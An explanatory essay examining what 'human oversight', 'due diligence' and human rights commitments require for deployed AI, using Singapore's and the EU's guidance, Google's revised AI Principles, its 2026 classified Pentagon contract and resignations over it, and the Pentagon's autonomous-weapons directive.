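# Human oversight and due diligence as requirements for deployed AI: what the terms demand in practice

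## What human oversight, due diligence and human rights law mean

Companies, armies, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend or make decisions about people: whom to interview, whose insurance claim to pay, whom the police should stop. The policies, contracts and laws that govern these uses contain the same few phrases: a system must have "appropriate human oversight", its makers and users must exercise "due diligence", and its use must comply with international human rights law. Each phrase has a reasonably settled core meaning, but how much it requires depends on the surrounding wording and on who has final authority to interpret that wording.

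### Human oversight

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people can understand, watch, correct or stop an AI system in use. Engineers and regulators usually sort these arrangements by the person's role in the decision. For example, if an online shop uses AI to handle refund requests, a human is in the loop when a clerk must approve every refund before the shop pays it. The human is on the loop when the system pays or refuses on its own but a clerk watches and can step in, and out of the loop when nobody can override the system's decision.

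Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) uses this scheme in its guidance for companies, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. A company decides how much to involve people by estimating how likely and how severe any harm would be. A doctor who uses AI to suggest diagnoses keeps the final decision, while a shop that recommends groceries can let the AI work without human involvement, because the customer still chooses whether to buy. The company makes these estimates itself, and the PDPC advises it to weigh the risks against its commercial objectives in light of its corporate values. Two hospitals using the same method could therefore choose different degrees of human involvement.

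The scheme fits less well where the software is an AI agent, which plans and carries out many steps by itself. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA, describes four levels of human involvement, ranging from a person approving every action to the agent working without approval, possibly with an audit afterwards. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, so it recommends human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before an agent deletes data or makes a payment. Whoever chooses the checkpoints therefore decides how much oversight there is. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's examples, can read files without approval but needs it to edit them or run commands, and users can loosen or tighten these defaults for each project.

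A person overseeing an automated system may still fail to catch its mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite one's own evidence against it. Another is lack of authority. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power over how Ofqual applied the algorithm. This example comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.

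The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" only where the person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" only where it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. Applying these demanding definitions requires comparing results with and without the person. European data protection law uses a related test, meaningful human involvement, which depends on whether a person really took part in a decision or only confirmed the machine's output. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, asked whether a human's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic.

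IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long each review takes. Neither number is conclusive. A reviewer who almost never objects may be approving proposals without checking them, or the agent may almost never be wrong. Telling the two apart requires cases in which someone already knows the right answer.

### Due diligence

In business, due diligence is the check a company makes before buying another. To protect itself, the buyer looks into the other company's contracts, finances, pending legal claims and contaminated land before deciding whether to go ahead and at what price. Lawyers also use the term for a much older standard of conduct, which Bonnitcha and McCorquodale trace to Roman law in *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles*. A Roman was liable for accidental harm if he had failed to act as a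 prudent head of a household would have. That standard shaped the modern law of negligence and passed into international law, where it mostly governs what a state must do about harm that other people cause. For example, a state must take reasonable steps to prevent people on its territory from injuring foreigners, but it does not have to guarantee that no one ever does.

Due diligence in this second sense is a duty of conduct, as opposed to a duty of result. A surgeon has a duty of conduct to treat the patient competently, even if the patient doesn't recover, while a courier who has promised to deliver a parcel has a duty of result to deliver it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2025) relied on this distinction in its advisory opinion on climate change. It held that under the Paris Agreement states have a duty of result to prepare and maintain national climate plans, while it assesses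 their duties of conduct by whether they exercised due diligence and used their best efforts. A duty of conduct can still be demanding. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's explanation of the opinion, a state acts wrongfully if it fails to use all the means at its disposal to achieve the aim.

The same distinction applies to duties concerning AI. Keeping a log of the system's decisions and naming the employee who supervises it are duties of result, and an outsider can check fairly quickly whether the log or the name exists. Taking reasonable care that the supervisor notices errors is a duty of conduct, so anyone judging it has to decide what reasonable care would have involved.

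The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) joined the business practice to the concern with harm to others. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, developed them over six years as the UN's special representative, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They describe human rights due diligence, a continuing process aimed at harm to people's rights. A firm may run it inside its ordinary risk management, provided that it looks beyond risks to the firm itself. The process has four parts:

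- The company assesses the actual and possible effects of its activities on people's rights, with expert help and in consultation with the people it may affect. It does so before a new activity or product launch and at intervals afterwards.
- It acts on the findings, which means giving somebody the responsibility, the budget and the authority to respond.
- It tracks whether the response works, using indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company.
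- It communicates what it has done. Where the risk of severe harm is high, it should report formally.

Alongside this process, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should help to remedy it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has its own six-step version of the process.

How a company should respond to a harm depends on its part in it. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes, it should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the conduct of whoever else is responsible. The hardest case is when a supplier has not contributed to the harm but its product is directly linked to it through a customer. The supplier then has to consider how much leverage it has, how severe the abuse is, how crucial the relationship is to its business, and whether leaving would itself hurt people. If it has no leverage and cannot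 gain any, it should consider ending the relationship. A firm that sells AI to an army or a police force may well be in this position.

Bonnitcha and McCorquodale argue that the UN Guiding Principles mix due diligence as a buyer's process with due diligence as a legal standard, and so leave unclear whether diligence excuses a company when harm happens anyway. On their reading, a company must remedy the harm it does itself however careful it was, and diligence matters only for harm that third parties do. Ruggie and Sherman, a former legal adviser to the UN mandate, deny that there is any confusion in their reply, *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles* (2017). They object mainly to limiting diligence to third-party harm, which they say would shrink what companies owe when their business partners do the damage. The two sides are closer on a company's own harm than the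 tone of the exchange suggests. The commentary to the Guiding Principles also warns companies not to assume that due diligence will by itself absolve them from liability, so it serves only as evidence in their favour.

### Human rights law and the law of armed conflict

International human rights law consists of treaties and custom that bind states. Nolan's *Mapping the movement* describes the traditional view that national governments have the duty to protect human rights, under rules that come mostly from treaties and that states may then write into national law. A state must respect rights in its own actions and protect people against abuse by others, including companies. This second duty is again one of conduct. The state chooses among policies, laws, inspections and courts, and breaches its duty if it fails to take appropriate steps.

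The Guiding Principles describe a corporate "responsibility to respect" human rights rather than a "duty", and they create no new obligations in international law. Ruggie and Sherman describe this responsibility as a social norm, which a company meets to keep its "social license to operate". It covers at least the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main UN covenants that followed it, and the core labour conventions, and it applies whether or not the local government honours those rights. A company that ignores it has generally broken no treaty, and any legal consequences come from national law, for instance on negligence or discrimination, or from the company's contracts. Some legislatures have since written human rights due diligence into statutes on matters such as modern slavery and conflict minerals.

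When a police force and a shopping centre buy the same face-recognition software, human rights treaties apply directly to the police but only indirectly to the shopping centre. A state keeps its human rights obligations when it hands a service to a private firm, and under the Guiding Principles it should oversee the firm adequately and make its expectations clear in the contract.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is separate from human rights law. It governs how parties to a war may fight, including whom and what they may attack, what precautions they must take, and how they must treat prisoners and the wounded. Human rights law still applies in wartime, but a killing that it would forbid in a city at peace may be lawful on a battlefield. The United Nations text lists states' humanitarian-law obligations as additional to the steps it recommends, and under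 it, companies in conflict zones should also respect humanitarian law. A company's promise to follow "human rights law" therefore does not fully show what it will accept in a military contract, and a promise of "lawful use" may refer to either body of law or both.

### Rules, standards and the case for vague words

Legal theorists call "a licensed doctor must sign every refusal" a rule and "refusals must receive appropriate review" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. A speed limit is a rule because someone decides in advance how fast people may drive, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because someone decides what counts as excessive after the driver has acted.

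Kaplow argues that rules take more work to write than standards, because the lawmaker has to gather the information beforehand. Standards take more work to follow and enforce, because everyone bound by them has to predict what a judge will decide, and the judge then has to decide it. If the same situation comes up thousands of times, it is more efficient to settle it once in a rule. By this reasoning, a rule suits an insurer's refusals of claims fairly well, but not a new kind of AI agent. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, which matters here because a long document can look stricter than it is. IMDA's guidance on agents, for example, runs to more than fifty pages but leaves each organisation to set the amount above which a payment needs human approval.

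One good reason to write standards for AI is that the technology changes. IMDA revised its guidance in 2026 after comments from more than sixty companies and expects to keep revising it. Few legislatures could match that pace. Another reason is that contexts differ. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) accepts lighter oversight for low-risk processing and calls for formal, fail-safe arrangements where the risk to people's rights is high. One fixed rule would be too heavy for some of these uses or too light for others. The PDPC observes that a human in the loop is not feasible in high-speed financial trading.

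Vague words also help people to agree. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale think Ruggie chose the term "due diligence" as a clever and deliberate tactic, because business people, human rights lawyers and governments all knew it, though not in the same sense. Ruggie and Sherman say the Guiding Principles succeeded where more conventional initiatives had failed. But the disagreement returns when somebody has to apply the words to a case.

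The Conversation's *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, a 2018 commentary, criticised Google's promise of "appropriate human direction and control" because Google had not explained who decides what is appropriate, or on what basis. If the company decides, it judges its own compliance. It is also often the only party that knows what stricter oversight would cost, so it can claim that more would have been unreasonable. Compliance then becomes hard to test. An auditor can count doctors' signatures, but to audit "appropriate review" the auditor must first decide what would have been appropriate, and the company will argue for its own definition.

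Both arguments are sound, and which should prevail depends largely on whether there is an adjudicator to interpret the wording. Kaplow's account of standards assumes one who decides after the event what the standard required. As a court or regulator decides more cases, "appropriate" can become quite exact. A company's own policy usually has no adjudicator, so the word may stay as vague as it was when the policy was published.

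### Four questions

For any text that demands oversight, diligence or respect for human rights, four questions show how far it binds.

1. Who decides what is enough? It may be the company or agency itself, its customer, a regulator or a court.
2. What must someone do or record? A signature, a log or an impact assessment (a written analysis, made before use, of whom a system may harm, how, and what will be done about it) leaves something to examine. A general promise of care may leave nothing.
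3. Who can check? A record that only its maker may read is of little use to the person on the receiving end of a decision.
4. What follows a failure? The answer ranges from bad publicity to a cancelled contract, a fine, or a court order to stop.

Under the Guiding Principles, the company decides what is enough, since its processes need only be "appropriate" to its size and circumstances. The Principles do specify some steps, including adopting a public policy at the most senior level and carrying out the four parts of due diligence. Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to communicate, although this should be enough for them to evaluate its response. The Principles set no penalties of their own for failure, so any penalty has to come from national law.

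## Google's AI Principles and its Pentagon contract

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a petition, and Google let the contract expire, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The principles set out seven objectives and listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy. In February 2025 Google removed the list and relied instead on a general promise of oversight and due diligence. Fourteen months later it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work, over the objections of hundreds of employees.

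### The list of 2018

Google (2018) ruled out:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

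Google's list of AI uses it would not pursue was less strict than its critics and admirers tend to remember. For example, it left Google free to support surveillance that stayed within accepted norms, though Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* describes it as a promise not to build AI for use in weapons, or AI whose main purpose is surveillance. The first item had an exception for cases where Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The second covered technology made mainly to hurt people, which arguably excludes a general-purpose language model. In judging other uses, Google would consider, among other things, whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order. It also warned that the list might evolve.

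Still, an outsider could check whether Google had kept to at least part of the list. If Google had agreed to build a missile's guidance system, it would have broken its principles no matter how carefully it had reviewed the contract. Human Rights Watch isn't sure how far Google followed the list in practice, but notes that workers could at least cite it when they objected to a project.

Google's AI Principles contained vague wording from the start. The 2018 objectives promised "appropriate human direction and control", a phrase that a commentary in The Conversation criticised at the time. But the 2018 principles also named uses of AI that Google would refuse to pursue, and since 2025 they have not.

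### The sentence of 2025

Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to "align with user goals, social responsibility" and "widely accepted principles of international law ...". The last phrase also appeared in the old list.

Google does not name anyone to judge what oversight is "appropriate", so the company decides. It can match the oversight to the risk, but whatever it chooses counts as appropriate unless someone inside the company disagrees and has the authority to insist.

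Google may use "human oversight" to mean its own managers' oversight of a product's release. In January 2026 Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that Google ensures human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms across model development and product launch. She was giving evidence to the inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (the transcript's heading misdates the session to 2025). A member asked what would happen if an AI went rogue even with humans watching it. Walden described executives who review the risks before a launch and processes for monitoring them afterwards. Under this usage, a customer could run the product with nobody reading its outputs, and Google could still say it had kept its promise.

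Walden's evidence suggests a demanding meaning for "due diligence". She called the UN Guiding Principles the core and foundation of Google's human rights work, which would bring in all four parts of the UN process, including reporting to outsiders. But the sentence doesn't mention the UN text, so someone reading only the AI Principles could equally take the phrase in its ordinary business sense. A "feedback mechanism" can be anything from a thumbs-down button to a complaints office. The 2018 objectives promised appropriate opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal, but the new sentence includes only feedback.

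The words "align with" make the biggest difference. In 2018 Google said it would not build technology whose purpose contravened human rights principles, and a single contract could have broken that commitment. In the 2025 sentence, Google promises to have mechanisms for aligning with those principles. If a customer violates somebody's rights despite the mechanisms, Google has arguably still kept its promise. A duty of result (not building certain technology) has become a duty of conduct (taking steps towards a goal), and only Google judges whether it has met that duty. Human Rights Watch complains that the company doesn't explain how its products will align with human rights.

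Google lists "user goals" first among the three things to align with and does not say which prevails in a conflict. The reason for including them may be innocent, since engineers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what its user wants. With most products the question of which prevails rarely arises, but it does when the user is an army or a police force, because the people whose rights are at stake are not the user. Under the old list, human rights limited what Google would do for any customer, but now they are listed alongside the customer's goals. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

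James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post. They pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and thought the technology should develop under "core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They also called for companies and governments to cooperate on AI for national security, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) recounts. This is a serious argument for dropping a flat refusal to build weapons, because a democracy that expects to need AI for its defence has few companies to get it from. The case for dropping the fourth item on the list is much weaker, since competing with China doesn't require a company to keep the option of building technology whose purpose violates international law.

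The two critics want different remedies. The NYU Stern Center accepts that Google needs to stay competitive, but asks it to justify the change and detail the safeguards that will keep it within human rights and humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch argues that voluntary guidelines can't replace enforceable law, as shown by how easily Google dropped its own red lines.

### Google's internal reviews

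Walden told the committee in general terms how Google applies the promise. Her team advises product groups on possible human rights impacts, carries out and oversees due diligence, and consults people outside the company. It assesses how severe a harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether it could be remedied. The rights most often at stake are free expression, privacy and non-discrimination. She said Google launches a product only where it has been able to assess the risks and mitigate them appropriately. Google also publishes model cards, which summarise a model and its testing, and reports on its responsible-AI work.

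Walden did not name a product that a review had stopped or changed. The committee asked mostly about children, bias and false answers, and didn't ask about military customers. But when a member asked who should answer for harm from a model's fabricated output, Walden said responsibility should differ between developer, deployer and user, depending on the harm and on who was more culpable. Baroness Kennedy asked why it shouldn't fall on whoever profits. In a defence contract, Google is the developer while the Pentagon deploys and uses the system, so under Walden's approach much of the responsibility would probably pass to the Pentagon.

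The best evidence that internal review has some effect is Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon contest. The Pentagon had offered $100 million in prizes for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of drones by voice, and Google had advanced in the competition. On 11 February 2026 Google told the government that it was withdrawing, officially for lack of resources. The Next Web reports that, according to records seen by Bloomberg, the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google apparently still distinguishes between selling a general tool and building a weapon, much as it did in 2018. But the public learned of the review only in late April, from a news report that contradicted the official explanation, and nobody outside the company can tell what test the reviewers applied.

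### The classified contract

Google signed the Pentagon deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement, and Google said it had amended an existing contract. The Information, a technology news site, reported the deal's wording from an anonymous source. Reuters could not verify that report, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post. However, a source confirmed to Axios that the deal allows "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*).

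The government has not released the text of Google's 2026 classified-network agreement. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 heavily redacted pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They cover earlier prototype deals, each worth up to $200 million, that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed in July 2025. Google was to lead seminars for the Pentagon on "responsible AI", but the Google papers have no section on oversight. The Intercept was still waiting for the classified-network agreement in September 2026. Any reading of that agreement therefore rests on a few sentences, which other clauses could strengthen or weaken.

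The contract reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", but says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" certain uses. "Is not intended for" describes a purpose and forbids nothing. "Should not" is closer to a prohibition, but a drafter who wants to create a duty normally writes "shall not" or "will not". "Should not" therefore "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", wrote Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, in a comment that appears in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. If the Pentagon used the system in one of these ways, Google could say that it had made its wishes clear, but probably not that the Pentagon had broken the contract.

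The clause names "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (including target selection)" and adds the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". It is unclear whether the qualification applies to both uses or only to weapons. If it applies only to weapons, the clause discourages all domestic mass surveillance. If it applies to both, the clause doesn't discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as there is appropriate human oversight, such as an analyst who reviews the names the system flags.

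American courts have a presumption in favour of each reading of the clause. One applies a phrase at the end of a list only to the last item, and the other applies it to every item. Journalists have also paraphrased the clause both ways. The Next Web reads the contract as discouraging mass surveillance outright, while EconoTimes, relaying a BBC report, writes as if both surveillance and weapons require oversight. The drafters could have avoided the ambiguity by putting the weapons and their qualification before surveillance. Google's spokesperson repeated the ambiguous order in a public statement.

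Even on the stricter reading, the surveillance limit is narrow. It covers only "domestic" surveillance, so it did not reassure René Mayrhofer, an Austrian professor who was Google's director for Android platform security. *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports his fear that the Pentagon could use Google's AI for mass surveillance of EU citizens, including him. Inside the United States, the limit's effect depends largely on what counts as mass surveillance. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan (2026), for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that authorities can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to assemble it into detailed profiles of people's lives. The experts consider this mass surveillance in practice, but an agency could call it ordinary data analysis.

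The reported text doesn't say what oversight is appropriate for weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, points out in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon, ignoring protest from over 600 employees* that the text doesn't require a human to intervene between identifying a target and ordering fire. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons uses similarly open language, so Google could not expect the Pentagon's rules to supply a precise meaning.

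Two further provisions limit Google's control over how the Pentagon uses its models. Under the first, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google could in principle object to an unlawful decision, but only if it learned of one. The Next Web reports that Google cannot see the Pentagon's queries or the models' answers on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. The second provision requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Bullock reads this as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that interferes with a lawful purpose. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards.

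There are respectable reasons for both provisions. A commander can't wait for a supplier's approval in the middle of an operation, and voters can remove a government but not Google's board. Filters written for the general public would also obstruct legitimate work, since a bomb-disposal unit needs answers about explosives that a consumer chatbot should refuse. Google told the Washington Examiner, for *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, that providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security", and that it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

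These reasons are hard to reconcile with the due diligence that Walden described. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a supplier should use its leverage over a customer that abuses rights, but under the reported terms Google gave up much of that leverage in advance. It could still decline to renew the contract, but only if it learned enough about the Pentagon's conduct to have a reason.

### The staff protest and Google's reply

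On the day Google signed, hundreds of its AI researchers were urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they wrote that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". Their main argument was that Google's representatives could not know how a classified customer used the technology, so the only way to avoid association with serious harm was to refuse all classified work. They did not trust even strict contract wording if nobody at Google could verify compliance. More than 580 people had signed by then, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, and a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan.

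Google didn't announce the deal to its staff. Transformer found only a note in an internal newsletter in which Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, supported a "consensus" on the lawful use of AI without mentioning a contract. A later memo told employees that the company "proudly" works with the US military. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, who said management had encouraged people to trust the leadership, "but it's all left very broad".

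In 2018, a petition and some resignations were enough to end Google's work on Project Maven. Beatrice Nolan's sources think employees now have less influence, because of layoffs and because Google has closed many of the internal forums where they used to organise. Google can also point out that several competitors accepted the same "any lawful purpose" terms. In 2024, it fired more than two dozen employees after protests against its Israeli cloud contract.

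Resignation was the option left to employees who objected. Mayrhofer sent colleagues a farewell letter on 18 May titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", according to AskFuzz's *Google director quits over military AI contract*. He acknowledged that a tenured professorship made leaving easier for him than for others. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in October, telling the BBC that Google's oversight was not "sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified use. Liguori left the same month. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, and told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people.

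Google told the BBC that it follows "a consistent process" for public-sector contracts, including compliance with its acceptable-use policies and its AI Principles, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). It added that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that its policies forbid retaliation. Liguori, however, said her employment contract bars her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Google's reply is also less reassuring than it would have been before 2025, because reviewers no longer have a list of forbidden applications that can clearly rule a contract out, and must judge, mostly by their own opinion, whether it meets a promise of "appropriate" oversight.

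### Turner's framework

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, proposed more definite terms to Google before it signed the contract. In his resignation post, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight procedures, which specialists in military and surveillance law had praised. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but it did not advance further before Google made the deal. Turner later published a version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

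The first of its two red lines would bar Google's AI from any system that selects and engages targets unless a human exercises "appropriate human control" over each engagement. The Pentagon contract also uses the word "appropriate", but Turner defines the phrase. An identifiable person, accountable under the relevant law, must form an independent judgment about the target, the risk to non-combatants and the requirements of the law of armed conflict. A system that recommends targets too fast, or too many of them, for anyone to evaluate properly fails the test even with a human nominally in the loop. Automated defences against incoming missiles are exempt.

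The second red line forbids using AI to profile people from bulk data unless investigators have already identified them on specific grounds. Turner includes commercially purchased data, which closes the gap that worried Beatrice Nolan's legal experts. A judge would have to approve any individual analysis of Americans or anyone on US soil. Non-Americans abroad get weaker protection, with exceptions for war zones. Turner admits that this difference reflects politics, since the moral case against such profiling doesn't depend on nationality.

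A review body of seven senior staff would apply the red lines. At least four would come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with government, and one from a field such as the law of war. The body would review contracts that might involve targeting or profiling before signature. The rest would proceed at once and be checked afterwards. The body could not block a contract, but if it found a violation, only the chief scientist or the chief executive could approve going ahead, and would have to explain the decision in writing. A yearly report would tell all employees working on AI how often either had overridden the body. An engineer could also ask whether a particular project had gone ahead against the body's finding, and refuse to work on it if it had.

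The framework also restricts where the models run, because Google can't easily enforce a promise on a network it can't monitor. Applications near either red line would have to stay on systems that Google can monitor and where it has the technical ability to suspend service within 72 hours. Isolated networks would get only narrow models for tasks such as translation or maintenance, under licences that expire after a year. These restrictions address the employees' objection about verification more directly than any definition of "appropriate" could.

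In Kaplow's terms, much of this consists of rules, such as numbers of seats, deadlines, and a required written explanation, but the central test of human control remains a standard. Turner's reviewers would consider how long a person has for each decision and how many recommendations each person handles, but he deliberately sets no thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to enact a "five-second rule" for AI weapons so that operators have at least a few seconds to think, Axios reports. Compliance with such a rule would be easy to check, but an operator could wait five seconds each time and still approve everything. Turner's main addition is a named group of people who must say whether the oversight is good enough, with a record of any disagreement from the company's leaders.

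The plan has several weaknesses as a check on Google. The chief scientist would appoint the members and could remove them, though only with a written explanation. The public would not see the findings or even the yearly count. To make the plan attractive to management, Turner has a company lawyer attend all deliberations so that they fall under attorney-client privilege. Turner also suggests that Google could later disclose selected records to defend itself against a negligence claim. Someone injured by a Google system would then struggle to obtain the same records. The use of privilege might not even work for Google, since American courts don't treat a discussion as privileged merely because a lawyer was in the room, and a company that discloses the favourable part of a privileged record may have to disclose the rest.

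A Google sales manager would also complain about delays and suspensions. Turner says he capped delays at ten days, but his text allows the body ten business days plus up to ten more, counted only from when the body confirms that the paperwork is complete. The body itself decides what counts as complete. Suspending a service during a military operation could also put soldiers at risk, so Turner allows partial restrictions in such cases.

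Turner himself lists the most practical objection, that the Pentagon would have refused, and it probably would have. His terms require the government to show Google its legal reasoning and accept a neutral auditor, and the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for insisting on less. A federal judge overturned that decision in August 2026, too late to help Google negotiate in April. The framework would still have served a purpose if the Pentagon had refused, because Google would have had to choose openly between the contract and its red lines, and under Turner's procedure its AI staff would have known which it chose.

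## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment in weapons, and OpenAI's contract

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012. The latest published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires tests, training and, for some weapons, the approval of senior officials. It bans no type of weapon and doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though people often take it to require a human in the loop. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, the contract relied on Pentagon policy to define its limit on autonomous weapons.

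### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

A drone that circles over an area looking for tanks is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out each tank, or if the operator picks one particular formation of tanks and the drone works out the order and timing of its attacks. But if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because a type of target doesn't count as a selected group under the directive. If a supervisor can step in to stop its attacks, the directive calls the drone "operator-supervised", which is still a kind of autonomous weapon.

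A weapon's category depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it as well as on what its software can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm on their own, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. A drone used this way is semi-autonomous, even though it has most of the abilities of an autonomous weapon. Commanders may not later switch it to autonomous attack without the approvals required for an autonomous weapon.

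The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters for companies that sell language models, because a model that reads intelligence reports and drafts a list of targets for officers to consider may fall outside the directive, even though the list influences whom the army attacks. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out military actions in several steps.

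### Testing, training and senior review

Testing accounts for much of what the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" means in practice. The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. When the software changes after the first operational tests, the services must test the weapon again.

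These requirements are easier to check than human judgment. A tester can release the drone over a firing range, jam its radio and count how often it strays outside the boundary. But the directive sets no limit on how often it may stray. It requires the services to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Under that definition, they don't have to reach the lowest possible risk, which they could do by never firing. That is reasonable for a weapon, but somebody still has to choose the acceptable level.

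The services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment and to understand what the weapon can and can't do. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. An inspector can confirm that the training took place and the controls exist, but a tired operator may still miss a mistake.

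Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

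Before development, officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the military service has planned its tests, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the service must have demonstrated that the controls and training allow appropriate human judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must also have completed a full review, which covers the law of war. The Pentagon may not develop or field the weapon without the officials' approval.

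The Pentagon therefore names the people who decide what is appropriate, which Google's principles don't do. These officials are told to verify that a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", but they get no guidance on how much that is for a given kind of weapon. The officials and the members of the working group that supports them all hold posts in the department whose weapons are being judged. The directive doesn't require the officials to publish their decisions or reasons, and it sets no penalty for a service that skips a review.

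Congress receives limited information about the process. Its defence acts for 2024 and 2025 require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees when it changes the directive, and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously
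- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming.

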